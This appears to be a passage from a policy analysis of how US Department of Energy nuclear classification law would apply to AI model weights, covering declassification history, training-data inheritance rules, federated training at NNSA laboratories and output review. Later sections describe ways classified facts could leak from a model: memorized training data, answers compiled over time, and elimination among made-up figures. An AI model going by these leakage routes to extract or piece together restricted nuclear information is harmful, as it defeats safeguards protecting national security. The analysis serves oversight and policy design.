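FOIA has no such exemption, but it gives access only to agency records, and it is doubtful whether weights are records. They could qualify because the law covers electronic formats and DOE's own order defines a document as any recorded information, whatever the medium. But a model could also be considered a tool for producing text, more like a computer program or a laboratory instrument than a record of what the agency knew or did. This objection is weaker if the model can recite its training reports, because the file then partly serves as an archive. Weights might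 also fall outside FOIA because contractors run the weapons laboratories, and DOE might not control every file on their computers.

If either kind of request got past these obstacles, Part 1045 would require DOE to review the file line by line, which it could not literally do for weights. DOE would probably withhold the entire file, because reviewers could not separate a part that was safe to release. A requester who appealed would be asking a senior official to reconsider a review that nobody had been able to carry out as prescribed.

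DOE can also simply report an earlier result if it has reviewed the same information within the past two years. It is unclear whether this would cover a retrained model, because the file would be new even if DOE considered the information in it to be the same. When another agency forwards a request, DOE can refuse to confirm or deny that the matter exists if its existence is classified. Such a refusal is unlikely for a project the laboratories have publicised, but possible for a model built for a secret programme.

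A requester might learn more by asking for the paperwork about the model, such as the list of training reports, the memorandum on weight transfers between the three laboratories, or the signed decision that classified the file. Parts of these would probably be classified too, but because they are ordinary documents, reviewers could redact those parts and release the rest.

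## The undue-risk test and the subject reviews of the 1990s

If DOE declassified every fact behind a weights file, reviewers would have no secrets to look for in it. DOE has declassified facts in bulk, mostly in the 1990s, when it re-examined almost everything it kept secret.

### Seven criteria for undue risk

DOE must declassify any Restricted Data (RD) that it can publish "without undue risk to the common defense and security", according to the U.S. Code's *Classification and declassification of Restricted Data*. Congress did not define undue risk, but the phrase allows some risk, and Congress chose it in 1954 to replace a stricter standard. *A summary of declassification policies for the different categories of classified information* records that the 1946 Act allowed publication only if it would not adversely affect the common defense and security. Read literally, that standard would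 have ruled out publishing anything of the slightest military use.

Part 1045 turns the phrase into seven criteria, which the Code of Federal Regulations' *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI* sets out:

1. Is the information so widely known, or so obvious to experts, that classifying it would damage the credibility of the system?
2. Would publication help someone develop countermeasures to a US weapon, or otherwise put one in jeopardy?
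3. Would it significantly help a potential adversary to develop or improve nuclear weapons, or to make material for them?
4. Would it help terrorists to build a weapon or use nuclear material in an attack?
5. Would it harm US foreign relations?
6. Would it benefit the public, for example through debate, education or economic growth?
7. Would it benefit a government programme by cutting costs or making the programme more acceptable to the public?

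DOE uses the same list of criteria to classify new information and to declassify old information. The rule does not weight the criteria, so two careful officials could reach different conclusions.

Significant doubt bars the Director of the Office of Classification from classifying new information, but the wording of this rule covers only the initial decision. When someone asks DOE to declassify an existing secret, DOE must evaluate the seven criteria, but no rule requires it to resolve doubt in favour of release. A fact discovered in 1960 could therefore stay secret even though DOE would have to leave an equally harmless new one unclassified.

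Anyone, including a member of the public or a laboratory, can send DOE a written declassification proposal. The proposal describes the information and may include a reason. People with access to the classified information must send their proposals by secure means.

### Where the argument starts

Before weighing the criteria, DOE looks at a list of presumptions. It presumes that detailed designs of nuclear explosives, even for retired weapons, and the vulnerabilities of US weapons to sabotage are RD. It presumes that basic science, magnetic fusion and the general effects of nuclear explosions are unclassified. It presumes the same of the types of waste that weapons plants produce, the mere presence of a material at a DOE site, and anything solely about health or the environment.

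The presumptions hold "as a rule, but not necessarily in every case", so an official who disagrees with one has to justify departing from it. None of them mentions models. The presumption that mathematics is unclassified applies to mathematics as a subject. It would not cover a warhead's dimensions just because someone had written them as a table, and a laboratory that invoked it for a model because weights are numbers would face the same objection.

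### The Openness Initiative

In March 1990 DOE's Under Secretary ordered a study of whether the classification system, then more than 40 years old, still fit current conditions. The resulting *Classification Policy Study*, dated July 1992 and circulated by the Department of Energy (1993), drew on more than 200 interviews. Its working group considered abolishing the RD system and declassifying all weapon designs, but rejected this as infeasible. It also considered moving RD into the system for National Security Information (NSI), but judged the RD system better suited to long-term protection of scientific information.

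Many interviewees thought DOE classified too much, though they did not agree on what it should release. The working group therefore recommended a top-to-bottom review of nuclear weapons information and suggested repeating it about every six years. It expected reviewers to favour releasing information such as the yields of nuclear tests and the size of the government's inventories.

Hazel O'Leary, President Clinton's first Secretary of Energy, started releasing information before that review began. On 7 December 1993 she announced the Openness Initiative and disclosed that the government had kept a fifth of its nuclear tests secret, including some that released radiation. She also released figures on plutonium production, the locations of part of the plutonium stockpile, information on fusion energy, and the amount of mercury used in weapons production. In June 1994 she released more about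 the production of nuclear material, the testing programme and the weapons stockpile. DOE held 28 public meetings between the two announcements.

Accounts differ on how much DOE disclosed about test yields. Meserve, Albright and colleagues (1997), a panel of outside advisers to DOE, wrote that the department published the remaining secret test dates and yields in late 1994. The National Research Council's *A Review of the Department of Energy Classification* (1995) says that disclosing the yields of tests after 1962 still required the Defense Department's agreement. The current presumption covers only a yield range, such as 20 to 150 kilotons, which may explain the difference.

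In July 1996 Russia's atomic energy minister gave O'Leary the first official list of Soviet nuclear tests, and its foreword cited the American publication. Russia may have had other reasons for releasing the list, but the episode is fair evidence that a release can improve foreign relations as well as harm them.

### Old secrets and new proliferators

The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, had convened a committee at O'Leary's request. It found that officials had read "undue risk" during the Cold War as a demand to counter even the remotest threat. The committee wanted DOE to put the burden of proof on whoever argued for secrecy, and to classify information only if the damage from release clearly outweighed the public benefit and the cost of keeping the secret. DOE estimated the direct cost of secrecy at nearly $100 million a year. The committee thought the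 indirect costs, such as lost productivity, were probably several times larger.

The committee wanted to keep some old information classified. The Soviet Union already knew how to build simple weapons, so an early American design was a minor secret during the Cold War. But a country or terrorist group with few specialists might find the same design more useful than a modern one.

Iraq had just provided an example. Meserve's panel recounts that in June 1991, international inspectors followed trucks leaving an Iraqi military site and photographed equipment for enriching uranium with giant magnets. Iraq had based the equipment on American machines from the 1940s, which the nuclear powers had long ago abandoned for more efficient methods. When Iraqi engineers failed to improve some key components, they went back to the original American design.

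This is the best argument against assuming that information no longer needs protection once the technology is obsolete. It also applies to a model trained on a laboratory's oldest reports, because a user who asked for the simplest workable method might get what a beginner needs.

### The Fundamental Classification Policy Review

In February 1995, DOE began the review that the 1992 study had recommended. Albert Narath, then a Lockheed Martin executive, led more than 80 senior people from DOE's sites and the Defense Department. DOE's *Report of the Fundamental Classification Policy Review Group* (1997) describes how they worked.

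Seven working groups divided up about 50 headquarters classification guides. The groups' subjects included weapon design, weapon science, the production of nuclear material, military reactors and the security of DOE sites. These subjects overlapped deliberately so that more than one group could examine a difficult subject. Members needed clearances because they had to discuss secrets, but the organizers also held public meetings, invited written comments and published a draft in February 1996.

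Narath's group asked how well secrecy could protect each kind of information. A government can keep a shipping date secret by guarding it well, because an adversary cannot work it out by research, but any skilled scientist may discover a fact of nature independently. Technical methods fall in between, since there may be several ways to build the same device. The group therefore considered how much time and money an adversary would need to find something out. A capable AI model could reduce both, even if nobody had trained it on a secret.

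The group proposed 21 principles. The central one was that classification must rest on "explainable judgments of identifiable risk to national security and no other reason". Under this principle, the government would have to justify secrecy, so DOE would not need to show that a release would benefit the public. This favors openness more than the seven criteria do, because they treat public benefit as a factor to weigh.

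But when the group applied its principles to weapons information, it told reviewers to err on the side of protection. It recommended declassifying 62 topics and protecting 137 others more strictly. Both lists were in classified appendices that DOE left out of the public version, so outsiders know the totals and some examples but cannot check most of the choices.

| Subject | Release | Keep secret |
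|---|---|---|
| Weapon materials | Many associations between a material and a weapon | How the weapon uses the material |
| Nuclear material | The government's total stocks, except tritium | The key features of practical enrichment methods |
| Retired weapons | Production and dismantlement rates, once dismantlement is complete | The designs |
| Reliability | Some requirements, case by case | Current assessments of stockpiled weapons |
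| Army power reactors | Everything about the discontinued programme | – |

The group also wanted three changes to the Atomic Energy Act. The first would have ended the "born secret" doctrine by limiting RD to data that the Secretary of Energy had designated. The second would have let the Secretary reclassify some declassified information, which the group doubted the Act allowed. The group argued that officials would release more if they could correct a mistake. The third would have let the government treat Formerly Restricted Data (FRD) as NSI.

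### A precedent in computer codes

The closest thing to a neural network in the Review is a weapons code, a computer program that simulates part of a nuclear explosion. When the government wrote its old policy on codes, only weapons laboratories had computers powerful enough to run them. By the 1990s many universities had such computers too, and outside researchers could help improve the methods.

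Narath's group recommended that codes already classified stay classified. A new code would be classified if it contained weapon design information or classified material properties, or used certain methods specific to weapons. It would also be classified if its developers had "normalized" it to nuclear tests or other classified experiments, meaning they had adjusted it to agree with the results.

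Training a network on classified measurements is similar, because the training program adjusts the weights until the outputs agree with the data. If the analogy holds, a reviewer could classify the weights by showing that the laboratory had fitted them to classified measurements, without extracting any of those measurements. The group used the same reasoning for formulas that describe how materials behave under pressure. It wanted the formulas used in weapon calculations to stay secret because they "may embody empirical information" from classified experiments.

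The analogy between codes and weights is imperfect because a code's author usually knows which constants came from a nuclear test and may be able to publish the program without them, while a laboratory cannot pick out and remove the classified information in an ordinary set of weights. The analogy is also of little use for a model fitted to two classified reports among a million public ones, since a code's authors deliberately adjust it to match a few important experiments.

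Under another of the group's rules, an analysis is classified if it uses material properties in an unclassified range to determine properties in a classified range. If a model learned only from published physics and then calculated a classified value, this rule would make its answer RD. The rule would not settle whether the weights are RD, because they existed before anyone asked the question.

### What DOE and Congress adopted

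By the end of 2000 DOE was tracking 72 technical recommendations from the Review, ten more than the 62 topics in Narath's report. The Department of Energy's *Annual Report on the Restricted Data Program* (2001) gives their status:

| Status at the end of 2000 | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| DOE had fully implemented the declassification | 45 |
| DOE had approved it and was revising the guides | 18 |
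| Agencies were still discussing it | 5 |
| DOE had cancelled or removed it | 4 |

DOE thus approved 63 of the 72, or 88%, though some approvals took more than three years. Some of the reasons it published match the criteria closely. In June 2000 it declassified which weapons had cores containing plutonium but no uranium, because it judged that this would not significantly help another country build or improve a weapon. In September it declassified the scientific principles of shielding against X-rays, provided they did not reveal any weapon's vulnerabilities, because private companies were advertising their expertise on the internet. Both decisions departed from the presumptions, so DOE had to justify them publicly.

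DOE was slower to adopt the stricter protection. A second review by several agencies rejected the proposal to raise some design information to Top Secret, because the benefit would not justify the cost of the extra security. Instead, DOE raised certain information from Confidential to Secret, and the second review recommended tighter controls on who could see a small part of the rest.

Meserve's panel supported the Review and wanted Congress to require an affirmative government act before any information became classified. Its support is less independent than it looks because Narath sat on the panel and two other members had worked on the National Research Council's study. The panel also acknowledged that it lacked the expertise to re-examine the Review's technical conclusions.

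Congress did not make the change, so new information within the RD definition is still presumptively classified, and FRD still exists. If Congress had required an affirmative act to classify new information, a laboratory's new weights that revealed existing secrets would still have been classified. But a novel weapon design produced by a model would not have been RD until the Secretary designated it.

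DOE still declassifies information, but on a smaller scale. The Federation of American Scientists' *Energy Dept Issues More Declassification Decisions* describes a handful of actions a year. A 2018 action covered the plan to move a metric ton of plutonium from South Carolina to Los Alamos.

### Declassified facts in classified documents

These reviews changed the classification of facts, not of the documents that contained them. A 1958 report on mercury pollution did not become public when O'Leary released the total amount of mercury. If the report also mentioned a weapon component, someone still had to read it and remove that passage.

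The National Research Council reported that DOE had already made all health and environmental information unclassified in principle, but much of it was still inaccessible in classified files. DOE estimated, very roughly, that it held 280 million classified pages. Reviewing them by the usual methods would have taken almost 9,000 person-years. The committee decided that declassifying files in bulk was too risky and suggested that DOE experiment with using artificial intelligence to identify the documents most likely to contain RD.

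In fiscal year 2000, DOE reviewed about 2.5 million pages and found 1.8 million of them unclassified or no longer classified. Even if every page had come from the backlog, DOE would have needed about 110 years to finish the backlog at that rate. It also classified roughly 600,000 new pages that year.

A lawsuit over radioactive releases from the Rocky Flats weapons plant shows how badly DOE could underestimate this work. The residents' lawyers wanted records about missing nuclear material. In December 1995 DOE estimated that it would have to review 11,000 pages. By February the estimate had risen to 670,000, and the plant's contractor had found another 1,500 reels of microfilm. DOE increased the review staff from 14 to 28 but still could not meet the court's deadline, and the judge held it in contempt. The lawyers eventually agreed that most of the effort was a waste, because reviewers could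 release so little of what they read.

### Congress orders a second look

In 1995 President Clinton's Executive Order 12958 directed agencies to declassify most historically valuable NSI once it was 25 years old, even if nobody had reviewed it. The order did not cover RD, but an old State Department file could contain a paragraph of RD that its author had never marked, and the department might release that paragraph with the rest of the file.

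Congress responded in October 1998 with a section of the *Strom Thurmond National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1999*. The section required agencies to check such records page by page for RD and FRD unless the records were "highly unlikely" to contain any. In 1999 Congress extended the requirement to records that agencies had already found suitable for release. People usually call the two laws the Kyl-Lott amendments, after their Senate sponsors.

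Congress passed the laws in reaction to the speed of declassification across the government. They left O'Leary's decisions about particular facts in place. DOE's reviewers looked for still-classified information that other agencies had released by mistake.

In its first large audit, DOE examined 52 million pages and found about 40 that were classified. Government Executive's *Energy Department reports on releases of nuclear information* (2002) described a later group of documents from the 1950s to the 1970s, which covered weapon design, naval propulsion and old storage depots. DOE withdrew them from public access.

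Aftergood (2006) reported in *DOE Reports on Inadvertent Disclosures of Classified Info* that the search had covered 204 million pages by August 2006 at a cost of nearly $22 million. The figures were obtained by the National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified records. The Asia-Pacific Journal put the number of withdrawn pages at 6,640, or one in about 31,000, which works out to roughly $3,300 per withdrawn page. Most contained FRD, such as the past locations of weapons, rather than weapon designs. In a later batch of about four million pages, the Department of Energy found a higher rate, with 339 pages of RD and 854 of FRD, or one classified page in 3,400.

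William Burr of the National Security Archive accepted that DOE had good reason to retrieve weapon designs, but objected that it had also impounded documents with little or no sensitivity. He doubted whether adversaries would have found the few dangerous pages among so many. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2006) described a case in which DOE withdrew seven reels of microfilm to secure nine classified pages, which also removed 2,100 harmless pages. The Federation of American Scientists later blamed the page-by-page rule for slowing the release of old records on any subject.

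The critics are right that the search was poorly targeted, since the United States gained little by hiding where it had kept bombs in 1957. But cost per page is a poor measure of the search's value, because one page of design information could do more harm than a thousand pages about depots. The $22 million is also small compared with the cost of a single weapons programme.

Burr's point about the haystack does not apply to a neural network. Unlike a reader in an archive, who has to open the right box, a user of a model only has to ask about the subject, and the model may supply a fact from a report the user has never heard of.

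Both requirements are still law, and Congress moved them to a different part of the U.S. Code in December 2025. The U.S. Code's *Review of certain documents before declassification and release* (2025) requires DOE to check for RD in any of its documents that contain NSI before releasing them. This check would apply to a set of weights if it counts as a document and retains something from an intelligence report. The page-by-page rule in the U.S. Code's *Protection Against Inadvertent Release of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data* covers automatic declassification, which a model trained in 2026 would not reach until about 2051. Reviewers would then have to decide how to check the model page by page, unless they could show that it was highly unlikely to contain nuclear secrets.

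### Why a leak does not end secrecy

The National Research Council thought that the publication of a secret should count heavily in a decision to declassify it, but should not settle the decision. An expert can often tell which of several published claims is true, while a less experienced weapons programme may waste years on the wrong one. If DOE declassified the true claim, it could save that programme those years.

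Narath's group took the same view. A secret that one country has stolen may still be worth keeping from others, especially if every government that knows it stays silent.

DOE can therefore keep a fact classified for decades after the public has read it. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime atomic bomb project, wrote in a July 1945 memorandum how much plutonium the first test device contained. The memorandum reached the media, but DOE did not declassify the amount until April 2000. It declassified the amount so that the government could confirm the memorandum's figure.

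If someone stole a laboratory's classified weights and posted them online, the weights would remain classified. Employees could not treat the posted copy as public, and people with access to RD could not confirm that it was genuine. The laboratory would have to keep protecting its own copies. That might look absurd, but it would at least avoid signaling to a foreign government that the posted file was worth studying.

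A leak might eventually support declassification under the first criterion, which concerns widely known information. This criterion would be awkward to apply to weights, because a million people could download the file without any of them learning a particular secret. DOE would have to ask which facts users had obtained from the model, and it might declassify those while keeping the rest secret.

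### A model trained on one subject

Suppose a laboratory has trained a small model from scratch on 40 years of corrosion tests of one alloy. The chemistry is ordinary, but DOE has classified the tests because they show that a retired weapon contained the alloy. The laboratory proposes that DOE declassify this fact.

The case for release is good. The weapon is no longer in service, so publication would not help anyone defeat it. Knowing the name of the alloy would save a foreign weapons programme little work as long as the design stayed secret, and it would be no use to terrorists. No ally has objected. Chemical companies use the same alloy and would benefit from better predictions of when it will fail, and the laboratory could save money by working on the model with universities. Because the fact is not widely known, the first of the seven criteria does not support release.

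DOE accepted similar reasoning in 2000 when it disclosed which weapons had cores made only of plutonium. If it accepted that reasoning here, a reviewer would not have to test what the model had memorized, but would still have to confirm that the training files contained nothing else. If one of the corrosion reports also gave the dimensions of the weapon part, the decision about the alloy would not cover those dimensions, and the laboratory would have to retrain the model without that report.

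### A model trained on a whole archive

The criteria do not lead to such a clear answer for the model trained on twenty thousand weapons reports, because each criterion applies to only some of the reports.

| Criterion | Corrosion model | Archive model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Already widely known | No | Some facts are, many are not |
| 2. Countermeasures | No risk, since the weapon is retired | Serious, if reports cover weapons in service |
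| 3. Help to foreign programmes | Little | Potentially years of work |
| 4. Help to terrorists | None | Serious, if reports cover sabotage or simple designs |
| 5. Foreign relations | No effect expected | Harmful, if reports contain allies' secrets |
| 6. Public benefit | Moderate | Large, across many fields |
| 7. Benefit to government | Moderate | Large |

Part 1045 does not provide for DOE to weigh a model as a whole and declassify it because its benefits to science exceed the risk from a few secrets. The criteria apply to information, and the rule on declassifying information expressly excludes documents and other matter that are classified because of what they contain. DOE would have to declassify each fact on its merits. If a reviewer then found one fact in the weights that was still classified, the model's usefulness would not justify clearing them.

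Declassifying facts also frees documents much faster than it frees weights. Suppose each of the twenty thousand reports contains five classified facts, and DOE declassifies 95% of all such facts at random. The chance that a report has no secrets left is

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

so about 15,500 reports could become public. Real secrets are not scattered at random, and DOE would be unlikely to release anything close to 95% of a weapons archive. But even after such a generous decision, the model would still have learned from about 4,500 reports that contain secrets, and its weights would need the same review as before. The review would be somewhat easier, since testers would have fewer facts to look for.

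A decision to publish a model would also be harder to correct than a decision to release paper records. When DOE found classified pages in the National Archives, it could remove them from the shelves, and few people had probably read them. Once a laboratory publishes weights, anyone can copy them, and the laboratory cannot recall the copies. Users can keep probing the model for years with methods that did not exist when DOE approved the release. An official judging undue risk would have to allow for secrets that the best available tests had missed.

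A laboratory that expects to share its work could train a separate model on each subject. If DOE then declassified the facts about the alloy, the laboratory could give the corrosion model to the universities and keep the weapon-design model on the classified network.

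## Classifying a model by its training data and reviewing only its outputs

DOE could settle the status of most models without examining their weights. It could give each model the highest classification level and category found in its training data. It could also leave the weights classified and review only the outputs that users want to take off the classified network. A laboratory could do both, using the training data to decide where a model may run and reviewing outputs before they leave that network.

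### Status from training data

Part 1045 already requires laboratories to protect unreviewed matter at the highest level and category it might contain. A rule that classified models by their training data would make this temporary precaution permanent. DOE would have to issue the rule in a classification guide, because derivative classifiers cannot make new policy. The rule might be worded like the invented topic on training source.

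A reviewer would determine the level and the category separately. Suppose a laboratory trains a model on 3,000 reports marked Confidential/RD and one intelligence memo classified as Secret National Security Information (NSI). The highest level in the collection is Secret and the most restrictive category is RD, so the model is Secret/RD, although none of the documents has that marking.

If the laboratory then builds further models from this one, the reviewer repeats the calculation at each step:

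status of new model = highest of (status of each parent model, status of each new training file)

A parent is any earlier model whose weights or answers went into the new one.

The rule is easy to apply because the reviewer needs no knowledge of neural networks or weapon design, and a simple program could do the calculation. A laboratory would know a model's status before training it and could choose a suitable computer network for the work. Two laboratories with the same records would reach the same answer, regardless of their testers' skill.

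Part 1045 contains no rule that a model inherits the classification of its training data, though some people outside DOE write as if it did. *Securing Sensitive AI*, a marketing article by the contractor Everforth ECS, states that models trained on sensitive data "inherit the same classification" because attackers can reconstruct training data from a model's answers or weights. This is a reasonable argument for caution.

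### Records of a model's ancestry

The rule depends on the laboratory keeping accurate records. For each training run, the laboratory would need a list of every data file with its classification marking and its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file. Many entries would be routine. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan* (2025) describes how the department publicly hosts unclassified research results, partly for use by AI systems. A laboratory could list those results as unclassified. It would have to list drafts that nobody had reviewed at the highest classification level of any information they might contain.

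The data list for a weapons archive would be sensitive, since report titles can reveal what a laboratory worked on. Anyone who falsified the list would risk punishment under Part 1045, where knowing, willful or negligent violations that lead to misclassification can bring anything from a reprimand to criminal penalties.

The laboratory would also have to record which earlier checkpoint each checkpoint was trained from and what data was used in that training. Engineers often convert a checkpoint to another file format or store its weights at lower precision. The converted file has a different hash but almost the same contents, so the record must link it to the original.

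Some influences on a model never appear among its training files. *Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs* (Carlson, 2026), a set of slides on the shared model that Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore trained, describes a method in which a second language model acts as a judge. The model in training writes answers, the judge scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the judge was trained on classified reports, its scores could push the new model towards classified facts even if the training files contained no classified documents. A complete record of the model's training would therefore list the judge as a parent model.

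*Distillation* raises a similar problem. A developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", often because the student is cheaper to run. The student may have a different design and share no weights with the teacher, but everything it learns through distillation comes from the teacher's answers. If the rule ignored distillation, a laboratory could avoid a model's classification by training a student to imitate it.

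Ancestry records also cannot list every page that an outside developer used to train a model. The three laboratories began with Meta's Llama 3 models and later added one of Nvidia's Nemotron models. DOE would probably have to start the records by assuming that published commercial models are unclassified. That assumption could be challenged. *AI “Born Secret”?*, an analysis from CITP at Princeton University, argues that the Atomic Energy Act's restrictions on nuclear data may well apply to AI models.

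### A family of four models

Suppose a laboratory downloads a public base model and builds three more from it.

| Model | Parents | New training data | Status under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | None recorded | Public text chosen by an outside company | Unclassified |
| Maintenance | Base | Unclassified repair logs | Unclassified |
| Weapons | Maintenance | 3,000 Confidential/RD reports and one Secret NSI memo | Secret/RD |
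| Alloy | Base and weapons | 50,000 answers about alloys from the weapons model, each of which reviewers found unclassified | Secret/RD |

The rule is hardest to justify for the alloy model. Reviewers have read every answer in its training data and found nothing classified. A book of those answers would be unclassified unless the collection as a whole revealed classified information. DOE could exempt student models trained only on reviewed answers, but it would then depend on reviewers to notice hints spread across 50,000 texts.

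The memo raises the weapons model from Confidential to Secret. Even if cleared testers questioned the model for a year and found nothing from the memo, it would remain Secret/RD because the rule depends on its training data. A second reviewer with the same data list would reach the same result. If the agency that wrote the memo declassified it, the model could drop to Confidential/RD, provided that DOE had worded the rule to follow each document's current status. Otherwise the laboratory would have to retrain from the maintenance model without the memo. To get an unclassified model, it would also have to leave out the 3,000 reports.

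If someone later notices that one of the repair logs contains a Secret/RD dimension, the maintenance model becomes Secret/RD. The weapons and alloy models already have that status, and the base model is unaffected because status passes only from parent to child. If the laboratory had given the maintenance model to a university, it would have to treat the transfer as a release of classified information. With good records, it could at least identify which other models to withdraw.

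Mistakes of this kind are likely in a large collection. When DOE searched other agencies' declassified files, it withdrew about one page in 31,000. At that rate, two million supposedly unclassified pages would include about 65 classified ones. A laboratory's own reviewed reports might have a lower error rate than old State Department files, but a single missed page is enough to change a model's status.

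### The cost of a single document

A single short document can raise the classification of the whole model. Carlson reports that Sandia's first set of laboratory data for the shared model had about 150 million tokens, or roughly 200,000 pages. A ten-page Top Secret memo would make up 0.005% of that collection, yet it would make every later version of the model Top Secret. The laboratory could then no longer run the model on the cloud that NNSA announced in June 2026, which is authorized for Secret/Restricted Data. Most of the model's intended users would probably lose access.

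An employee with access to the model could challenge this outcome. The Code of Federal Regulations forbids anyone to "unduly restrict dissemination by assigning an improper classification level" to nuclear information. DOE could reply that the facts in the memo are properly Top Secret and that the weights might contain them. This is a good reply while nobody knows what the weights contain, but strong evidence from the laboratory that they retained nothing from the memo would weaken it, because the legal test is what the weights contain or reveal.

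A presumption that laboratories could rebut would therefore fit Part 1045 better than an absolute rule. But to rebut it, a laboratory would have to find out what its model had retained, and the main advantage of an absolute rule is that it makes this investigation unnecessary.

The rule can also set a model's status too low. A post on a Canisius University blog describes a hypothetical setup in which a Top Secret language model checks the answers of a Secret one. If it found Top Secret information in an answer, the Secret model would become Top Secret, and its operators would have to take it offline. This could happen even if the list of training data were accurate, for example if the model combined several Secret facts into a Top Secret conclusion. DOE should therefore treat the level of the training data as the minimum level for the model.

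Agencies may also adopt different rules. In a notice on AI, the Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees the classification of NSI across the government, asked agencies to update their policies on classified information (ISOO, 2026). If the agency that wrote the Secret memo decided that models do not inherit the status of NSI, it would classify the weapons model differently than DOE would.

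### One model at three laboratories

The model that Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore built together shows how quickly the influence of training data can spread. NNSA's Advanced Simulation and Computing programme paid for the prototype, which Sandia's December 2025 release calls Chandler. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *ASC Federated Models*, the project aims to shorten the cycle for modernizing nuclear weapons, which takes more than a decade.

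The laboratories used *federated training*, which lets several sites train one model without pooling their data:

1. Every laboratory starts from the same weights.
2. Each trains its copy on its own data.
3. Each sends its new weights, but none of its data, to be averaged with the others.
4. The averaged weights go back to all three laboratories, and the next round begins.

In the simplest version, the average for each weight is

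w_new = (w_Sandia + w_Los Alamos + w_Livermore) / 3

After one round, the averaged model derives from all three collections. If Livermore's data included a single Top Secret report, the weights sent to Sandia and Los Alamos would also be Top Secret under the training-source rule. The laboratories would have to agree on a maximum classification level for their data before the first exchange.

The records would also grow quickly. Carlson describes test runs with eight rounds, each of which produces three local sets of weights and one average. A single run therefore creates 32 sets, and each needs an entry even if the laboratories delete most of them.

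Averaging gives the laboratories only limited protection from one another. Sandia knows its own weights and the average, so it can calculate the sum of the other two sets. For the team's larger models, a central server does the averaging, and whoever runs it could see each laboratory's weights separately unless the software concealed them. Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues (2026), in *From Pilots to Production*, acknowledge that shared weights can leak training data, and they list measuring this leakage under realistic conditions and at the largest scale as an unsolved problem.

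Jen Gaudioso, who directs the computing programme at Sandia, says the memorandum on weight transfer that the laboratories' managers signed also covers data management. Kotevska and colleagues write that "release reviews" help manage the risk of sharing weights. The laboratories therefore already review weights in some way before sending them, but the paper does not describe what a reviewer does or who can refuse to release them.

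It is less clear whether the laboratories have trained on classified data. Their published test used public scientific papers posted on arXiv since January 2024, after the cutoff for Llama 3's training data. The papers came to about 2 billion tokens, which the team split evenly between the laboratories. Sandia's release does not report that the team used classified data, and in it NNSA's Si Hammond described training on classified datasets as something the agency would need.

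In later accounts, Carlson lists "actual data from three labs" as the second dataset, and Kotevska and colleagues write that the laboratories moved the system to larger classified machines, including Livermore's El Capitan supercomputer, then used it to train models on "proprietary data" from all three sites. Kotevska and colleagues also mention a "classified portion" of the work that nobody can reproduce outside NNSA's facilities.

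By September 2026 the laboratories had most likely trained models on classified data, since they had little reason to put purely unclassified work on classified machines. But "proprietary" does not mean classified, and the classified portion could refer only to the machines. None of these accounts states that the data included RD.

According to Sandia's release, one aim of future research is a model that will not memorize or replicate the shared data but will "still understand it". Even such a model could reveal RD in different words.

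### The rule on output from classified systems

Output review lets a laboratory use a classified model without deciding exactly what its weights contain. The model's outputs are usually text, which a derivative classifier can compare with a classification guide.

Section 1045.145 of the Code of Federal Regulations covers output from classified computer systems. It requires no additional review if the output is a final product that an authorized person has reviewed and marked, or if it is a properly marked working paper. Otherwise, a reviewer must examine it "in accordance with § 1045.30".

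Section 1045.30 contains definitions but no review procedure. The procedure is in section 1045.125, which three other provisions cite for the same purpose, so the reference to section 1045.30 is almost certainly a drafting error. DOE amended other sections of Part 1045 twice in 2023 without correcting it. The error has little practical effect because section 1045.125 applies to any matter that potentially contains RD, but DOE should correct it before many people have to rely on the rule.

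Part 1045 does not define "output". The Department of Energy's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a policy on how its staff may use such systems, defines the output of generative AI as synthetic content that includes text, code, images, video, audio and other digital media. A checkpoint copied from a classified computer is also output in the ordinary sense of the word, so section 1045.145 arguably covers it. If so, reviewing only outputs lets reviewers avoid judging the weights only while the weights stay on that computer.

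The training-source rule also matters for models with no classified training data. ExchangeMonitor's *Los Alamos launches OpenAI models on Venado supercomputer* (2025) reports that the laboratory has begun running OpenAI's models for research on the nuclear stockpile. If Los Alamos has not trained those models on classified data, the rule would leave their weights unclassified. A model's answer could still be classified if an analyst pasted a classified report into the question.

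### Thousands of answers a day

Most answers would not need immediate review. If a model is Secret/RD, the program that displays its answers can date each one and mark it as a Secret/RD working paper. An analyst can read the answer on the classified network and use it in a report, which a classifier reviews once it is finished.

An answer needs its own review if the analyst wants to move it to an unclassified network, or if it reaches one of the usual limits for working papers, such as 180 days. If she wants to publish it, the Director of the Office of Classification or a delegate must review it.

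Suppose 500 analysts each ask 20 questions a day, and a reviewer needs two minutes for each answer. Reviewing all 10,000 answers would take 333 hours, or the full working day of 42 people. If analysts want to take only 2% of the answers off the network, only those 200 need review, which would take one person just under seven hours. The laboratory would need more than one reviewer, since each can judge only subjects she knows, but the work is manageable, and an automated filter might reduce it further.

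Saved conversations are a bigger problem. If the laboratory keeps all of them for more than 180 days, every answer eventually needs a review. It could delete them sooner, but its security staff would then lose the record they need to investigate a leak. DOE has the power to approve alternative procedures, so it could let laboratories keep the conversations unreviewed in a sealed archive until somebody wants to use them.

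Marking every answer Secret/RD would also put the same banner on warhead dimensions and on answers that contain nothing sensitive. Analysts might then stop paying attention to it.

With output review, the team on the unclassified network that wanted the materials model would not receive the weights. It could send in questions, wait for a reviewer, and receive the answers she cleared. That might be enough for 30 questions a week, but it would not help a team that wanted to train the model further or run it automatically on a million candidate alloys.

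### What a reviewer can miss

Reviewers need to see each question together with its answer. The answer "yes" is harmless by itself, but it may confirm a secret that the analyst put in her question.

Reviewers also need to know what the laboratory has already released. One answer might state that a project uses a certain furnace, and another, a month later, that the furnace handles only one component. If two reviewers clear these answers separately, neither may notice that together they reveal which component the project makes. Such facts usually appear together in a written report, but a model's users can collect them one sentence at a time. The laboratory could keep a searchable record of cleared answers, though that record might become a classified compilation.

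Wrong answers cause a different problem. Language models sometimes invent plausible numbers, so an analyst who asks for a weapon's yield 50 times might get several different figures. If reviewers withhold the correct figure but release the incorrect ones because they are not facts, an outsider can learn the yield by elimination. Reviewers would therefore have to withhold any specific figure that appeared to answer a classified question, whether or not it was correct.

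### Software, weapon parts and warhead inspections

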